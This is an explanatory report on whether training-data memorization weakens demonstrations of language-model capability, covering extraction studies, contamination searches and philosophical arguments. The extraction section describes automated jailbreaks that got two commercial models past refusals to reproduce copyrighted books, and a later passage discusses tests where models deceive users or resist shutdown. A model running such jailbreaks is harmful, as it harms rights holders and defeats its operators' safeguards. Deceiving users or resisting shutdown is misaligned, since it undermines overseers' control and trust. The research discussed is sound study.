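# Whether training-data reproduction undermines evidence of AI capabilities

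## What language models keep from their training data

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Developers build one by training it on an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and other writing, known as the training data or corpus. Most people learn what a model can do from demonstrations, such as passing a medical exam, proving a theorem or explaining a dangerous laboratory procedure. When a demonstration impresses or alarms people, others often reply that the model only reproduced its training data, so the demonstration is weak evidence of what the model can do. This reply is the reproduction objection. It is sometimes correct, and judging how much evidence the demonstration still provides requires some knowledge of what a model retains from its training data.

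### How a model learns text

A developer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), an article critical of the AI companies, gives the example of "hello, my friend" becoming "he", "llo", "my", "fri" and "end". The model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the corpus and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across trillions of tokens.

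To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

P(y₁…yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

The probability that a model writes an exact passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of one half, it will write that passage about once in a quadrillion attempts. At 99% per token, it will do so about 60% of the time. A long exact copy is therefore a strong sign that something in the model's parameters made nearly every token almost certain.

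This first stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it on example conversations, ratings of its answers, and problems with checkable solutions. All of this material is training data too. The later stages turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. They also make copying harder to observe, because a chat model given half a sentence does not usually just finish it.

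Training produces a list of numbers rather than an archive of the corpus, and no single number holds a particular page. But training does raise the probability of the exact sequences in the corpus, and for some passages it raises that probability so far that running the model reproduces them. OpenAI told the U.S. Copyright Office in 2023 that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from". The Atlantic calls it "lossy compression", the technique JPEG files use to store an approximate version of a photograph. The law professor Mark Lemley, who has represented AI companies, told the magazine he was unsure whether a model contains a copy of a book or a set of instructions for making one on request. The distinction matters in court, but it matters much less for judging a demonstration, since the model can output the text either way.

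In this report, *memorization* is the storage in a model of information specific to particular training texts, beyond the general patterns those texts share. *Extraction* is getting memorized text out of the model. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is about its outputs, and notes that a model can hold memorized text that nobody manages to extract. *Generalization* is success on cases that differ from those in the training data. A *capability* is whatever a system reliably succeeds at when properly prompted and equipped, regardless of the source of the success, so a model that recites a correct answer from memory is capable of answering that question. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers, or close equivalents,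 in the training data. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the means they already had.

### How much a model can hold

Memorization is hard to measure because a good model will sometimes produce text that was not in its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use the calculation 2¹⁰⁰ as an example. If the training data contains the question and its 31-digit answer, and the model later gives that answer, it may have either stored the digits or done the multiplication.

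Their way of separating the two is to count bits. A model that predicts a text well can serve to compress it, since a text to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to write down. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the kind of text in question. Their "unintended memorization" of a text x is

H(x | reference) − H(x | reference, trained model)

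where H is the length of the shortest description of x with those models to hand. If the trained model shortens the description beyond what general knowledge could do, it holds something specific to x.

To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can compress them only by memorizing them. The amount stored rose with the size of the dataset, then leveled off at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure is a lower bound because training may not find the best use of the parameters, but it was steady across models from 100,000 to 20 million parameters.

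Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, this model can hold 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or roughly 0.002 bits per training token. A random token from the 2,048-token vocabulary in the experiment carries 11 bits. Real text is far more predictable, but not plausibly by enough to make up the difference, so a model like this cannot contain most of its corpus word for word.

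The model can still store a lot of text. If we assume, for illustration, that a model with general knowledge of English needs about two more bits per token to store a specific text, a novel of 80,000 words, or about 107,000 tokens, would take up some 214,000 bits. The model would have room for well over 100,000 such novels if it stored nothing else. The calculation also extrapolates from a measurement on tiny models by a factor of 400, so only the orders of magnitude can be trusted.

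When the same researchers trained models on small sets of real web text, the models stored individual texts and could complete every 64-token training sequence from its first 32 tokens. Once the dataset exceeded the models' capacity, performance on unseen text began to improve, probably because the models had to reuse what they stored across texts. At the largest dataset sizes, they completed training sequences hardly more often than unseen ones. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, reports a similar change in image generators, which produced fewer copies and more new images as the training set grew.

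Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their text, so their result concerns typical text that occurs once and does not rule out memorization in large models. Real corpora contain many copies of popular books, licences and prayers, and each repetition raises the probability a model gives to that sequence.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) also dispute the argument that exact output is poor evidence of memorization because models can reproduce unseen text. They propose prompting the model in the same way with training text and with similar text from after the training cutoff, and claiming memorization only where the training text scores higher than the results on unseen text can explain. They tried this on Wikipedia with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. With targets of only 10 tokens, the model reproduced unseen endings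 about 24% as often as endings from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. This is why researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, around 37 words.

### Books recovered from commercial models

The clearest cases of copying easily pass that threshold. Cooper describes an earlier experiment that recovered the first Harry Potter novel, over 300 pages, almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose parameters Meta publishes. Commercial chat models add safeguards against this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested these safeguards in August and September 2025 and reported the results in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026).

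They supplied the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking the model to go on. After the opening they gave no more of the book's text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak, an automated series of garbled versions of the request that ran until one got past the refusals. The researchers counted only near-exact passages of 100 words or more. For the first Harry Potter novel their best runs gave:

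| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

These numbers can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed between models and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. As a control, the researchers tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and failed with every model.

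These results also aren't typical of an average book. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama was already known to have memorized heavily, and even so, most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. Claude reproduced more than 94% of four books, all of them very famous: the Harry Potter novel, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*.

GPT-4.1 produced no passage from *A Game of Thrones* that met the standard, but it did write a scene with the same characters meeting the same pale figures in the same wood, in different words. A measure of exact copying scores that scene at zero, even though it clearly draws on the book.

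*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports higher figures, with coverage of up to 85–90% of a book. The study trained commercial models further on one author's novels and then tested them on other books. Cooper argues that the measurement is invalid because it counts matches as short as five words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, and because the prompts contained detailed summaries that could leak the book's own phrases. Cooper works on competing methods and so is not neutral, but five words is well within the range where chance matches are common. The objection does not apply to the study's longest passages, which run to hundreds of consecutive words and which Cooper accepts as genuine.

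### Copying in ordinary use

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how often models copy their training data when users aren't trying to extract it. They collected 10,000 outputs for each kind of prompt from three base models whose full training corpora are public, and counted the outputs that shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the corpus. They chose that length because of the Wikipedia test by Cooper and colleagues, in which OLMo 2 reproduced 0.74% of 50-token endings from its training data and 0.02% of unseen ones.

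After everyday sentences that do not occur in the corpus, 0.4–0.9% of outputs contained a long match with it. When each of these sentences was tried ten times, 3.3–7.2% of them led to a long match at least once. The rate per output was 1.4–2.8% after sentences chosen to resemble the corpus and 9.0–13.6% after the opening of a training document. With no prompt, it ranged from 1.9% to 41.4% depending on the model and corpus. The highest rate was for OLMo 3 32B, whose long matches were mostly code and coding exercises. Long matches elsewhere were also mostly boilerplate: licences, page templates, and formulaic notices from old Danish newspapers.

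These rates come from base models and artificial prompts. Barmina and colleagues warn against applying them to chat assistants, whose later training could raise or lower the rate. The researchers' search also cannot detect paraphrase.

An older, much-quoted figure is that up to 15% of chat models' output overlaps with the web. It comes from *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024), and it is the share of characters that fall inside any string of 50 or more characters found in a large web snapshot. Fifty characters is eight or nine words, so the matches include phrases that thousands of people must have written independently, such as "cinematography is stunning, capturing the beauty" and "work together to increase your chances of". The Atlantic cites 8–15% under the heading of casual plagiarism, which is too strong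 a term for matches like these. Barmina and colleagues also cite a stricter, earlier result by Nasr and colleagues, who prompted open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and found that 0.16–1.4% of the generated tokens lay inside matches of 50 tokens or more.

Models copy some of their training text exactly, occasionally at the length of a book, but most of what they write is not an exact copy. Neither fact settles whether a given success came from recall. A model can memorize a great deal and still generalize, and *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes cases where memorizing helps a model generalize. For example, a system that stores the penguin as an exception can keep a simpler rule about birds. A model can also recall an answer but word it differently. The same essay reports that when researchers change a well-known brainteaser so that the solution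 becomes trivial, models often give the answer to the original. Many disputed answers are also just a number or a single letter, which is too short to trace to a source by comparing wording.

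## Which conclusion the objection is meant to defeat

Suppose a model reads the source code of a program and points out a security flaw. Someone then finds a public report of that flaw in the training data. People who raise the reproduction objection would say that the model only repeated the report, but they often leave open what this refutes. An observer might have drawn any of four conclusions from the demonstration:

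- The model can find this flaw.
- The model can find flaws of this kind in programs that are new to it.
- The model understands the program, or reasons about it.
- The model makes it easier for people to break into computers.

The discovery hardly affects the claim that the model can find this flaw. It removes most of the support for the claim about new programs, and it makes the demonstration useless as evidence of understanding. It may not affect the claim about break-ins, because many computers run old software with published flaws.

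### Success at the task itself

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), apply philosophical work on human abilities to language models. They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because their analysis does not require a model to be an agent.

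Success from memory counts under this definition too. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives one of the best arguments against reading much into test scores. Even so, Chollet accepts that performance on a task is the right measure when people want the system to do only that task, as specified.

But the success does have to be reliable. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring capabilities between models, counts a capability as present if

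average of m(model; q, p) over questions q and prompts p ≥ τ

where m scores the model's behaviour and τ is a baseline. The average must stay significantly above the baseline, and small changes in the wording of the question or prompt must not destroy it. A model that answers a question correctly only in its published wording fails this condition. Proof of recall alone does not show that a model lacks a capability, but proof that its success depends on the exact wording does.

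Many disputes about whether a model "can do the task" are about how broadly to define the task. Harding and Sharadin point out that testing an ability requires choosing test cases and a criterion for success. They imagine testing whether someone can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If the test uses only Yuan dynasty vases, success is evidence of the ability to judge Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are similar. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

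A contaminated exam has the same defect. If a bar exam's questions are in the training data, a pass shows that the model can answer those questions, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can answer questions a client might bring. So reproduction means there is good evidence only for a narrower capability, though sometimes that capability is enough. If users of a medical assistant mostly ask the textbook questions that its training data covers, a test on those questions resembles actual use, a property Harding and Sharadin call ecological validity.

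### Success at new tasks

The objection most weakens the claim that a model can handle new cases. The oldest form of the objection also targets this claim. In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Turing (1950) quoted her in the paper that proposed judging machines by their conversation, and gave several replies.

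Turing first agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to think a machine could originate anything, but this does not show that no machine could. To the complaint that machines never do anything really new, he replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. That is a fair reply to someone who counts all learning as reproduction, because people would then be reproducing too, but it does not help when a model's answer was already in its training data.

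In his most useful reply, Turing wrote that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out beforehand what they would do. People who think machines cannot surprise anyone assume that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. If that were true, working out consequences would have no value. The reproduction objection sometimes relies on the same mistake. A theorem can be "in the training data" because the data include a proof of it, or only because they include the axioms. If they include only the axioms, a model that proves the theorem has worked out the proof rather than reproduced it.

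When the answer really was in the data, Bayes' rule shows how much support the demonstration loses. Let G be the hypothesis that the model has the general ability and S a success on the test. Then

P(G | S) = P(S | G) P(G) / [P(S | G) P(G) + P(S | not G) P(not G)]

Suppose the prior probability that a model has the ability is 0.5, and that a model succeeds 90% of the time with the ability and 10% of the time without it. One success then raises the probability that the model has the ability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If the answer leaked into the training data, so that a model without the ability succeeds 80% of the time, the same success raises the probability only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53.

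| Belief about a leak | Success rate with the ability | Success rate without it | Probability of the ability after one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| A leak is as likely as not | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| A leak is certain | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| A leak is certain and also helps able models | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on them. The leak makes the success weak evidence for the ability, but not evidence against it. Success would be evidence against the ability only if models without it succeeded more often than models with it. If the leak made success certain for both, the probability would return to 0.5, where it stood before the demonstration. Finding the answer in a model's training data therefore doesn't show that the model can't reason. As the second row shows, a suspected leak weakens the evidence less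 than a confirmed one.

Further successes on the same leaked test add little evidence. Even if ten successes were independent, at rates of 0.9 and 0.8, they would raise the probability to only 0.76. They are not independent, because one leaked answer sheet can explain all ten. Without a leak, two independent successes would raise the probability to 0.99.

Chollet argues, in effect, that a machine is much more likely than a person to succeed at a task without general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that would also serve for many other skills. But with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge, Chollet writes, developers can "buy" as much skill as they like for a machine, which hides how poorly it generalizes. An exam that is good evidence of general ability in a person may therefore be poor evidence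 of it in a model, even if nobody leaked the questions.

Chollet concludes that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it had. On this view, skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task itself consists of learning many different skills. He uses this to answer the complaint that critics change their standard for intelligence each time a computer masters something. He argues that the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the researchers who created it. To measure skill acquisition, he designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that require only knowledge close to what humans are born with.

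This is a strong argument against inferring intelligence from skill, but a weaker one against the claim that a model can do new tasks of a given kind. A model trained on a million integrals may solve almost any new integral, including ones that nobody has solved before, even though that much practice makes the skill unimpressive by Chollet's measure.

His definition also has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition built around one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. It also warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially.

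### Understanding and reasoning

The best philosophical argument that reproduction can look like understanding comes from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981). Block set out to refute the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one party's remarks make sense. They might write that party's lines as Block's Aunt Bertha would say them.

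A simple machine stores the list. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the interrogator's second remark, it searches for conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, and so on. It could hold a sensible conversation for the full hour. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

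Block accepts that the lookup machine has the capacity to respond sensibly. He contrasts it with a two-way radio, which has no such capacity of its own and emits sensible replies only because a person at the other end hears the questions. So even in this extreme case of reproduction, the machine can do the task whatever the interrogator types, but Block claims that its performance is no evidence of intelligence.

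Block gives a second example, in which Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones looks brilliant until someone learns his method. Block argues that a performance is misleading as a sign of the performer's intelligence to the extent that it merely echoes someone else's.

Block argues that the lookup machine only has to be logically possible, because he is using it as a counterexample to a definition. His argument therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone could build the machine, even though he estimates, on assumptions he calls arbitrary, that there would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of 100 sentences, more than there are particles in the universe.

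That reply works for his purpose, but it limits what a sceptic about language models can conclude from his argument. At the storage rate Morris and colleagues measured, an 8-billion-parameter model can store about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. If it can converse sensibly on arbitrary subjects, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Block also says that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, whoever built it.

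Block also suggests a less demanding machine, which would combine a smaller store of conversations with a bag of tricks and would only have to do as well as most people. This hybrid is a more realistic worry about language models. To rule it out, researchers need to test cases where the tricks would fail or examine the model's internal processing. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes that the internal processing matters and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence. If that is right, good enough tests of behaviour could settle the question.

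The objection's usual name today comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). *Stochastic Parrots* describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities and without reference to meaning. It gives two reasons for denying that such models understand language. First, when researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding, they found that the models had been relying on those cues. Second, language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contains only forms, so the model has no access to meaning.

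The experimental evidence covers particular tests and the models of that time, such as BERT, so researchers would have to repeat the experiments for each new model. The theoretical argument does not depend on copying. If training on text can't give a model access to meaning, then the model doesn't grasp the meaning of any sentence it produces, whether new or copied. Searching the training data could not confirm or refute this. However, the argument assumes training on text alone, and developers now also train models on ratings of their answers and on problems with checkable solutions. Whether this gives a model anything beyond form is open to dispute.

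In an interview with Tech Brew (2021), Bender described the metaphor more modestly, as a warning not to be fooled by fluent text and to consider which patterns from the training data people want out in the world. Her advice about what to infer from fluency agrees with Block.

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) rejects both the description of language models as stochastic parrots and the idea that they reason as people do. Given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a language model will answer 12, because the examples add one to each sum. The paper argues that the model can't merely be producing the most likely next token, since the most likely continuation of "8 + 3 =" is 11. That doesn't follow, because a model computes its probabilities from the whole prompt, and 12 may well be the most likely token after those two examples. The example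 does rule out a model that retrieves whatever usually follows "8 + 3 =".

They call their own account "context-directed extrapolation". The prompt directs the model to relevant patterns in its training data, and the model extends them to the case at hand. They place this on a scale from education research that runs from remembering through understanding to applying and beyond. On this scale, models reach understanding, meaning they can classify, compare and explain familiar material, but they do not reach applying, which means using that understanding on new material where nobody has supplied the generalization. A model can thus understand by this standard but not by Bender's, so people who disagree about whether it "understands" may still agree about what it does.

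Their evidence includes Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking coloured blocks. Non-experts solved 78% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 35.6%. When researchers replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words, GPT-4's score without examples fell to zero. This is good evidence that GPT-4 depended on familiar wording, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result doesn't show that current models do too.

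Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues also require researchers to rule out both memory and extrapolation guided by the prompt before counting a success as a case of applying. Developers often keep their training data secret, and nobody knows how far extrapolation can reach, so hardly any success could pass this test. The lack of proven cases is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

Showing that a model reproduced its training data doesn't settle whether the model understands what it reproduced. A mathematician can recite Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes and also understand it. If a model recites the proof from memory, the recitation is not evidence for or against the model's understanding.

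### Risk

Jones's opponent still has to beat a grandmaster's moves. Likewise, the risk from a model depends on what people can do with its output, regardless of who first thought of it. Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can do something from the claim that a user can do it with the model. They note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model can't create it itself. Most claims about misuse are claims about users, so the relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what users can do.

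Bender, Gebru and colleagues treat reproduction as a cause of harm, although people sometimes call models parrots to calm fears about them. They argue that models will repeat and amplify the prejudices in their training data, and that extremists could easily fill recruitment boards with generated posts. They also describe an attack that extracted personal details from a model. They argue that this can do harm even if the details were already online, because the model gives people another way to find them. A later section considers whether the same holds for dangerous biological information.

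Proof that a model reproduced its training data lowers the estimate of risk when the feared harm requires something new. A model that can only recall published security flaws threatens computers that nobody has updated, but it is much less of a threat to an organization that installs every fix. A model that finds unknown flaws threatens both. Proof of reproduction lowers the estimate by less if the model can make many attempts at low cost.

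Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues go further and argue that their account allays fears of an "uncontrollable emergence of agency", because abilities that come from extrapolation are predictable and controllable. That goes beyond their evidence. Predicting what a model will extrapolate requires knowing what its training data contains and what follows from it. They acknowledge that much of the data is confidential, and Turing's point about consequences applies even to data that anyone can read. Their conclusion also concerns only one kind of risk, and criminals could still use a model's predictable ability to write convincing phishing emails.

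### Demonstrations of misbehaviour

Sceptics use a similar argument against tests in which a model deceives its users or resists shutdown. They say the model may only be acting out a story, because its training data contains many about scheming machines. These tests concern disposition, or what a system tends to do in given circumstances, rather than ability. If the sceptics are right, the tests are poor evidence about motives. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should not automatically treat outputs they label "deception" as signs of internal intent. It asks instead whether a stated test procedure can elicit the behaviour, whether monitors can detect it and whether developers can reduce it. But the tests still show a tendency even if the model is acting out a story, and a model with access to real files can delete them while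 playing a part. The story explanation matters more for predicting when the behaviour will occur. If it is correct, misbehaviour should be common in situations that resemble the stories and rare elsewhere, so a contrived test would overstate the rate in ordinary use. Researchers can check this by removing the storylike details from a test and counting how often the behaviour persists.

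## Searching the training data for the answer

The first way to check a reproduction objection is to find out whether the answer was in the training data. If the developer publishes the corpus, researchers can search it. Most developers don't, so researchers have to infer its contents from the model's behavior.

Finding a model's answer in the training data shows that the model could have copied it, but not that it did, since the model may also be able to solve the problem itself. Finding no match shows that the answer was new only if the search covered the whole corpus and would have detected the answer in different words, and hardly any search meets both conditions.

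### Searching for exact phrases

The simplest search looks for the answer's exact words in the training data. Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so search tools build an index first. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that covers all the training data of the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. Its index lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, as in a dictionary. To find the longest match for a passage, the tool looks up where the passage would fall in this order and checks the entries on either side. It repeats this from each token of the model's answer, keeps the matches that are longest and use the rarest words, and shows up to ten source documents for each. The process takes four and a half seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens.

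In one example, OLMo correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and the tool found part of the solution word for word in the training data. The matching text was a calculation of the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210. That calculation is useful in many problems, so the match doesn't show that the training data contained this problem. Liu, Blanton and colleagues themselves warn against treating the documents the tool finds as the cause of an answer.

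Exact search also misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming variables and other identifiers. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first, because each new name broke the match into short fragments that many other programs share.

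A low rate of exact matches is weak evidence of originality. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo 2's answers to moral questions and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% were in its decisions, but decisions are too short to contain many of the matching tokens.

Developers usually check whether a test question was in their training data by looking for a shared run of text, such as 50 characters for GPT-4 or 8 tokens for Llama 3. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, argue that no single length works well. They trained models, collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could complete exactly, deleted those passages from the corpus and trained new models from scratch. The new models still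 completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Some of these remained in the corpus as near-copies or overlapping fragments. Others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the passage. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches reduced the figure to about 1%.

### Searching by meaning

A *semantic duplicate* is a training text that poses the same problem as a test item in different words. To find semantic duplicates, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare two lists a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

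similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts usually score much lower. Similar texts may still pose different problems, so a person or another model has to read the closest matches.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, applied this method to Olmo 3, a newer model with public training data. They searched a 1% sample of the text used to train the base model and all the data used to turn it into an assistant. For the two programming tests, Gemini 3 Flash labelled a sample of the closest matches, and the researchers trained smaller models to reproduce its labels, which they did with 95–97% accuracy. The search covered four tests:

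| Test | Content | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Simple Python exercises | Semantic duplicates of every exercise |
| CodeForces | Competitive programming problems | Semantic duplicates of 77.5% of problems |
| ZebraLogic | Logic grid puzzles | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of puzzles |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries | No duplicates |

The programming figures come from checking the 100 closest texts for each problem. When the researchers checked only the closest one, the CodeForces figure fell to 28.4%, so the rate depends heavily on how many texts they checked. The rate may also include some loosely related problems, because the labelling criterion for CodeForces was whether seeing the training problem could help with the test problem, and a shared key insight counted. However, 99% of the base model's training text was not searched, and Spiesberger and colleagues expect that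 a full search would find more.

These rates do not show that anyone leaked the tests. Entry-level programmers can solve the MBPP exercises, and many people must have written up the same exercises independently. Such duplicates will accumulate as corpora grow, even if developers remove every exact copy.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half of each test except CodeForces, with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5. They tested the model on both halves. As a control, they trained Olmo 3 on texts that were similar to the test items but not duplicates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with ranges where they tried several versions.

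| Test | Before | Exact copies: trained half / other half | Semantic duplicates: trained half / other half | Similar texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 65.3–68.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 22.9 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 48.8 |

On the murder mysteries, the model improved just as much on the half it had not trained on, so recalling answers can't explain the gain. It had learned how to solve that kind of puzzle. Yet its score hardly changed on True Detective, a different set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization". The capability is real but narrow, so people who read a MuSR score as a measure of general reasoning would overestimate the model.

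Results on the other two tests were less consistent. Semantic duplicates hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and one version lowered the score by almost 9 points. On MBPP, exact copies raised the score by 17 points on the half of the test used in training and by only 2 on the other half, which looks much more like memorization. Semantic duplicates of MBPP also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the gain wasn't confined to MBPP. The researchers describe their MBPP results as somewhat noisy.

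In a further experiment with a smaller share of duplicates, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates of half the murder mysteries. The contaminated Olmo 3 scored 15 points higher than a version trained on clean examples on the duplicated half (66.4% against 51.2%) and 6 points higher on the other half (54.4% against 48.8%). Each half has 125 puzzles, so the 6-point difference is seven puzzles. The contaminated Qwen3 8B also did better than its clean version on the duplicated half, but it did worse on the other half (52.0% against 59.2%). These results are good evidence that a small share of duplicates helps with the duplicated questions, but not that it helps with the rest of the test.

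It is also unclear whether the experiment used a realistic amount of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues based the amount on an estimate that 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate a given MBPP exercise, but their appendix puts the frequency of semantic duplicates at no more than one in a million texts. If the second figure is more accurate, ordinary contamination would probably have a smaller effect. They conclude that recent gains on such tests reflect both real improvement and contamination.

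### Inferring what a closed corpus contained

*Membership inference* means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text. The simplest method measures the probability the model assigns to the text, but predictable text scores high even if the model wasn't trained on it. This method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) proposes a method that needs only the model's output. The method prompts the model with the beginning of a text, collects several continuations and measures how much they overlap with the real one.

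Such detectors are hard to evaluate. If all the unseen texts in a trial are newer than the training texts, a detector can succeed by recognizing a text's age. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues cite research that found systematic differences between the seen and unseen texts in existing trials.

A related test gives the model the first words of a test question and asks for the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it on Qwen2.5, a family of models known for high mathematics scores. One question in MATH-500, a widely used test, asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5 7B wrote the rest of the question exactly, worked through it and gave the correct answer, 7. Given the same words, Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

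Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math 7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, and Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. Neither model completed any problem from a set released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5. The comparisons with another model and with newer problems are both needed because the end of a question can often be guessed. When given 80% of each new problem, both models completed 5% of them word for word. Together, the two comparisons make it very likely that many MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's training data.

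Qwen2.5-Math also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when given only 60% of each question. This doesn't prove that it had memorized the answers, because a model that recalls the full question can then solve it in the usual way. The example can be solved by noting that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power exactly when n divides 24, and that 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. The test detects memorized questions much better than memorized answers. It also misses questions that the model learned from but can't recite, including most semantic duplicates.

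For multiple-choice tests, researchers can hide one of the wrong options, tell the model which option is correct and ask it for the missing text. The method needs only the model's replies. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tried it on six models with 513 questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option exactly 14.2% of the time. In a second task, they supplied a missing word from the question 47.4% of the time. Including partial matches, the researchers concluded that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorization.

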